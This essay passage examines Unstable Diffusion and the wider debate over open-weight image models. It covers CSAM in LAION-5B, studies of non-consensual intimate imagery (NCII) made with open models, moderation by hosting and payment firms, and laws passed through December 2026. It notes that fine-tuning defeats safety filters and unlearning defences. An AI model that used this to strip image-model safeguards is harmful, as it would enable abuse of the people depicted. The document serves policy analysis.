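In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM in LAION-5B, the base model's training data. Outside organisations had validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it removed more than 2,000 links to suspected material, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

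The 3,226 images are about one in 1.8 million of the collection's 5.85 billion links. Stable Diffusion's developers used only parts of the collection, so the number that reached the model was probably smaller, though Ó Ciardha and colleagues write that early versions did learn from at least some illegal material. But the Stanford team relied partly on PhotoDNA, a program that recognises copies of abuse images already known to investigators and would miss new ones. Because the share is so small, the model's ability to combine concepts is probably the larger technical danger. Using the images still wronged the children in them, whatever the model learned.

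Cleaning the collection did not change models already trained on it. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, told Fortune (2023) that such a collection should have stayed within research, if anyone built it at all. Fortune also reported that other applications still included an older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI says it did not release itself.

Even the narrow version of the pledge is hard to keep. If the people and programs sorting 30 million images got one in a thousand wrong, they would missort 30,000, and some of those could show children. Mink and colleagues cite research in which human raters disagreed significantly about which AI-generated images showed children. Anime makes sorting harder because a drawn character has no true age. The Kickstarter plan had set aside a third of its images for anime and cosplay.

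The pledge has some value because it commits the group not to train on sexual images of children or refresh the model's knowledge of what children look like. But to do what it said it would do, the group would have needed either filters that work or a base model that had never learned about children, which would have cost far more than it could afford. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite evidence that careful selection of the original training data makes a model more resistant to later tampering, though determined fine-tuning can still overcome that resistance. The group started from data that had not been selected this carefully.

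### Harms on record

The look-alikes show that the service's filter failed. No published account names a victim of NCII made on the site or a case of CSAM made there. This is only weak evidence that neither happened, because a picture copied from the site may not show where it came from, and the company does not appear to have published any count of blocked requests or closed accounts.

Some harms that writers mention alongside the service have no known connection to it. Plisio's account of the ethical problems opens with Brandon Ewing, a streamer on the video site Twitch, who in January 2023 accidentally showed viewers a browser tab open on a site that sold deepfake pornography of his colleagues. The images harmed real women, but Plisio offers no evidence that anyone made them with Unstable Diffusion's models.

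Reports about other hosted services give stronger reasons for concern. 404 Media found that non-consensual sexual images were a highly popular genre on Mage.Space, although the site's terms forbade them. Bellingcat's *OpenDream Claims to be an AI Art Platform* (2024) reported that users of another service, OpenDream, had generated CSAM. In July 2024, OpenDream's two most expensive plans let subscribers use sexual prompts and hide the results from its public gallery. Unstability has also advertised, and may have sold, a private mode that keeps pictures out of its public gallery; VideoSDK lists it as "coming soon". It is reasonable to want privacy for legal pornography, but privacy also prevents other users from noticing and reporting illegal pictures, so catching them depends on the company's own checks.

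Communities that ban NCII can still have members who make it. Mink and colleagues interviewed 28 makers of AI sexual content recruited from such communities, and three disclosed that they had deliberately made NCII. We can't infer how common this is from 28 volunteers, and the study was not about Unstable Diffusion's customers. Interviewees described methods including face-swapping, "nudification" services that make clothed people in photographs appear nude, and fine-tuning. Users can fine-tune the model that Unstable Diffusion gave away in January 2023, but its paid website apparently doesn't offer fine-tuning.

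## The case in the debate over open-weight image models, 2022 to 2026

Unstable Diffusion gave away a model in January 2023, as Stability AI had done on a larger scale the previous August. Critics were already arguing that Stability AI should not have released its model, and they cited Unstable Diffusion's first forum as evidence.

### The argument against the release

In autumn 2022 Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, pointed to Reddit's bans on r/unstablediffusion and two similar forums as a sign that people were misusing Stable Diffusion. Step by step, their argument runs:

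1. Stable Diffusion makes it far easier to produce NCII. Photoshop takes time and skill, while the new tools need a handful of pictures and no programming.
2. People began using it this way at once, as the Reddit bans showed.
3. Stability AI could have foreseen this, because users could simply switch off its safety filter.
4. The harm was avoidable, at least for a time. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own computers, filtered prompts and images and banned persistent offenders, and the three knew of no clear case of anyone making particularly offensive pictures with it.
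5. A company is responsible for all the foreseeable uses of what it releases, including those it forbids.
6. The benefits don't make up for the harm. Apart from entertainment, the three were not convinced that general image generators had any fundamental social benefit.

They concluded that Stability AI shared responsibility for the harm, and that OpenAI did too, because it had proved that such a model was possible and published many details of how it worked.

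They also drew a warning from how quickly Stable Diffusion was openly released, less than five months after OpenAI's paper on DALL-E 2. If rivals can copy more dangerous AI systems as quickly, one developer's precautions will protect people only until another releases a copy without those precautions.

The comparison with DALL-E 2 has held up fairly well. Researchers later got some explicit images out of DALL-E 2, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports no known evidence that anyone had used it to make non-consensual intimate images at scale. The 2022 post overstated how hard older tools were to use. It listed "nudifying" apps among the methods that needed a lot of data, time or skill, but DeepNude, a 2019 app, needed only one photograph of a woman and a click.

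Gupta, who wrote a column about the group's Discord server that November, was more concerned with the people in the pictures. Programs such as PhotoDNA recognise only known images, and a model can produce endless new ones, so a victim may have to keep reporting pictures and telling people they are fake. Gupta also saw a harm to artists beyond copying, because users who put an artist's name in an explicit prompt tie that artist to pornography. He warned that controls on a hosted version achieve less if people can modify an open version, and Unstable Diffusion later put itself in that position.

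### The case for openness

Mostaque had made the opposite case in August. In Parmy Olson's column in the Taipei Times, he said that "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" should not control such models, and predicted that 99% of users would have good intentions. He also said that fake images were coming anyway and that people would learn to disbelieve them.

Even by his figure, a million users would include 10,000 with bad intentions. Disbelief also does less to limit the harm of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) than of faked news, because a fake nude passed around by a girl's classmates humiliates her even if they all know it is fake.

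His claim that this was coming anyway is stronger. Hugging Face (2024) told the US government that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in saying so because its business is hosting open models, but Casper and colleagues had also called explicit image generators probably inevitable. They replied "not this soon", because a delay gives regulators and safety researchers time to catch up.

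Their argument is weakest in its account of the benefits. A reader of the post's shorter version, *OpenAI developed DALLE-2 to be safe. Then StabilityAI made an open-source copycat*, objected that artists and game developers would use these models extensively, that many amateurs can't afford paid tools, and that legislation and police should deal with abuse. Stability AI (2023) told Congress that open release lets developers adapt a model and offer the result through a hosted application, which Unstable Diffusion went on to do. Mercury's *Emad Mostaque, unleashing AI* (2022) gave the group as an example of how anyone could retrain Stable Diffusion to suit themselves.

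Casper and colleagues also gave no weight to the group's best argument, that adults should be free to make erotic pictures of invented people. Such pictures are lawful in many countries, and an open-weight model lets people make them in private. But a developer can't easily allow them while preventing NCII. As Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge, making consensual sexual images requires the same or very similar model abilities as making NCII and CSAM.

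A lot therefore depends on how much harm open weights add to what people could do without them:

$$\Delta H = H_{\text{with open weights}} - H_{\text{without open weights}}$$

The last term isn't zero, because Photoshop, older deepfake tools and closed models would still exist. In *Societal Risks and Well-Being* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that $\Delta H$ is positive for both NCII and CSAM, because open models let people make so many images so quickly. The agency wrote that most such material came from open models, although the fake nudes of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed one. It did not give a figure for $\Delta H$ and called precise estimates challenging.

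### Which models people use

In 2022 Congresswoman Anna Eshoo criticised Stability AI, partly because users of the anonymous message board 4chan had made degrading pornography with Stable Diffusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open Source Generative AI* defended the company against her criticism. Four years later, researchers counted what users of one part of 4chan were making.

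Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of threads from its Adult Requests board, beginning on 27 January 2026. Users there post a photograph of someone and ask others for a fake sexual picture or video. With the help of automatic classifiers, they counted 15,902 images and 8,203 videos as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). A commercial detector attributed 42.4% of the images studied to Stable Diffusion and SDXL, a larger model that Stability AI released in 2023. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

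The 42.4% represents about 5,700 of the 13,539 images that the detector classified as wholly synthetic. It leaves out 2,363 photographs in which someone had changed only the clothed parts, because the detector can't reliably identify which model edited those. The figure relies on the detector's top guess for each image, and some guesses are probably wrong. The study also counted every wholly synthetic explicit image as NCII because of where it appeared, so the total may include some lawful pictures of invented people. But the requests leave little doubt that most users wanted pictures of real people, since about three quarters of the 16,876 requests were for people who were not celebrities.

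Kamachee and colleagues studied video models, and explicit content in general. They took ten families of open-weight models, all with more than 10,000 downloads from Hugging Face in the month before 8 October 2025. They then counted search results for each on three ordinary and three explicit Reddit forums, on the model-sharing site Civitai, and on an archive of Civitai's models. For each family they calculated

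$$R = \frac{\text{share of explicit results}}{\text{share of other results}}$$

A value above 1 means that people favour the model for explicit content.

| What they counted | Model | Explicit results | Other results | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit search results | Wan 2.x | 40.1% | 15.8% | 2.54 |
| Reddit search results | Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% | 24.0% | 1.90 |
| Models on Civitai and the archive | Wan 2.x | 62.0% | 41.2% | 1.50 |
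| Models on Civitai and the archive | Stable Video Diffusion | 7.8% | 8.8% | 0.89 |
| Videos on Civitai | Wan 2.x | 94.1% | 90.6% | 1.04 |

Two models made up about 86% of the explicit results on Reddit. On Civitai, Wan accounted for 94% of the explicit videos, but people used it for nearly every kind of video, so that share does not show a special preference for it in explicit content. The researchers avoided looking for NCII for legal and ethical reasons, and assumed that models popular for explicit content are also popular for NCII. That assumption is plausible, but they counted pornography, much of which may be lawful.

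Casper and Yew also worked on this study, so it is not an independent test of their 2022 argument. Cui and colleagues provide a better test, and they also found that open models dominate.

Neither study measures Unstable Diffusion's own share. Kamachee and colleagues ranked video models. Cui and colleagues used a detector that identified only base models. Unstable Diffusion's models are fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, so the detector would presumably have counted their pictures as Stable Diffusion's, and the 42.4% could include many of them or none.

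Closed models can also produce non-consensual intimate images (NCII). Around the turn of 2026, people used Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress real people in photographs. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 270,000 a day. They counted about 590 a day on the 4chan board. The comparison is rough, because "sexualised" covers much more than nudity and the board is only one of many places where people share NCII. Keeping a model closed lets a company block NCII but doesn't guarantee that it will.

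### Where companies tried to stop misuse

A developer can try to limit explicit output by filtering the training data. Stability AI removed explicit images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, which comes close to an experiment on this approach. On Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 explicit fine-tuned models based on version 1, 186 based on version 2, and 19,015 based on SDXL. They infer from SDXL's popularity for explicit images that the company had resumed training on them.

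A drop from 37,075 to 186 looks like a triumph for filtering, but people hardly used version 2 for anything. There were 0.49 explicit models for every other model based on version 1, and 0.20 for version 2. That implies about 75,700 other models for version 1 and 930 for version 2, a fall by a factor of 81. The drop in explicit models then splits into two parts:

$$\frac{37{,}075}{186} \approx 199 \approx 81 \times 2.45$$

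The 81 reflects version 2's general unpopularity, and only the 2.45 measures a shift away from explicit content specifically. Filtering probably caused some of that unpopularity, since users complained about it loudly. But if filtering works mainly by driving people to another model, it does little good while an unfiltered one is available.

Developers can also use further training to remove what a finished model has learned about explicit images. Kamachee and colleagues cite one method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on such images. At one step a second on a home graphics card, that much fine-tuning would take about 42 minutes. This might deter a casual user, but not a group planning to train on 75 million images.

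Kamachee and colleagues think deterring teenagers is very valuable, because many people who make NCII are minors with few skills. They draw a comparison with piracy. When search engines removed links to pirated films and music, legal sales rose by 11% to 14%, although anyone determined could still find pirated copies. The 4chan board complicates this view, because people requesting material there need no skill. Just 61 regular posters supplied about a fifth of all the material there. Making the tools harder to use would deter people working alone much more than people who can ask an expert.

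Licences have done less. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence for the first Stable Diffusion, was meant to encourage open and responsible use, but Kamachee and colleagues call such terms effectively unenforceable once people have the weights. Stability AI's July 2025 ban on making explicit images, even lawful ones, with its current models matters more to a company that Stability can find and cut off than to an anonymous user at home. Six months later, Stable Diffusion and SDXL were still the leading source of images on the 4chan board.

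Sites that share models can do more, since most people get them there. In 2023 the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, complained that the code-sharing site GitHub hosted tools for making non-consensual intimate images. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the complaint named repositories for Unstable Diffusion, though someone outside that community may have created them.

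In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to reproduce real people's likenesses. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. Nearly all the explicit models that 4chan users shared were on a single archive site, and other sites had already deleted 63% of the models there at least once.

Hugging Face had told the US government that models designed for non-consensual intimate imagery were most like malware and that its content rules covered them. Its record is poor by that standard. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the site for making pornographic images of female celebrities. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined Spaces, the site's hosted applications, including some that the investigators set up themselves. Of the requests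 they monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Only 3% of the Spaces they audited showed any evidence of safeguards. Because Spaces are hosted services, open weights do not excuse the lack of safeguards.

Payment companies had more success. Civitai adopted its ban in response to new laws and pressure from payment processors, and it lost its card payments the same month. A site that sells subscriptions, as Unstable Diffusion's does, can't easily ignore them. But payment companies rarely distinguish NCII from lawful pornography. Patreon, for example, cited the card networks when it dropped tools for making explicit AI images of any kind. Payment companies also have little influence over a board like 4chan's, where people mostly make the pictures for free.

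### The law in December 2026

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate imagery, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request. The law might apply to the public gallery on Unstable Diffusion's site, but it doesn't cover someone who makes such an image and keeps it private.

Arkansas went further in April 2025 with Act 827. Kamachee and colleagues report that it lets the state's attorney general sue the developer or provider of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the generator lacked "reasonable safeguards". Unstable Diffusion could point to the filters on its website, but it would have much more trouble defending its downloadable model, which it can't filter.

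British law mainly targets users. Sharing non-consensual intimate images is a crime, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it an offence to create or request a fake intimate image of an adult.

A European Union ban on some of the tools themselves took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), forbids anyone to market or use an AI system that generates realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. It also covers CSAM. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

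The ban is narrower in practice than that wording, which seems to cover any model capable of NCII. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) described the deal in May as applying to systems marketed for producing NCII and to those marketed without reasonable safety measures. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives abuse detection as an example of such a measure. A pornography service can therefore stay on the European market if its filters are good enough. Unstable Diffusion's would have to be better than the ones that let through likenesses of Donald Trump in 2023. Its anime pictures should mostly fall outside the NCII ban, which covers only realistic images.

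The ban's effect on the downloadable model is less clear. The AI Act distinguishes between a model and a complete AI system, and a file of weights alone may not count as a system. If it does, its safeguards would have to be in the weights to keep working on a user's computer. The group had fine-tuned those weights to be better at generating explicit images.

Casper and colleagues had hoped that a delay would give regulators time to catch up. The American law came almost three years after Stable Diffusion's release and the European ban more than four, so a delay of a few months would have made little difference. Enforcement may take longer still. In late November 2026, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). Even a well-prepared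 regulator would have trouble fining a company that does not verifiably disclose where it is based.
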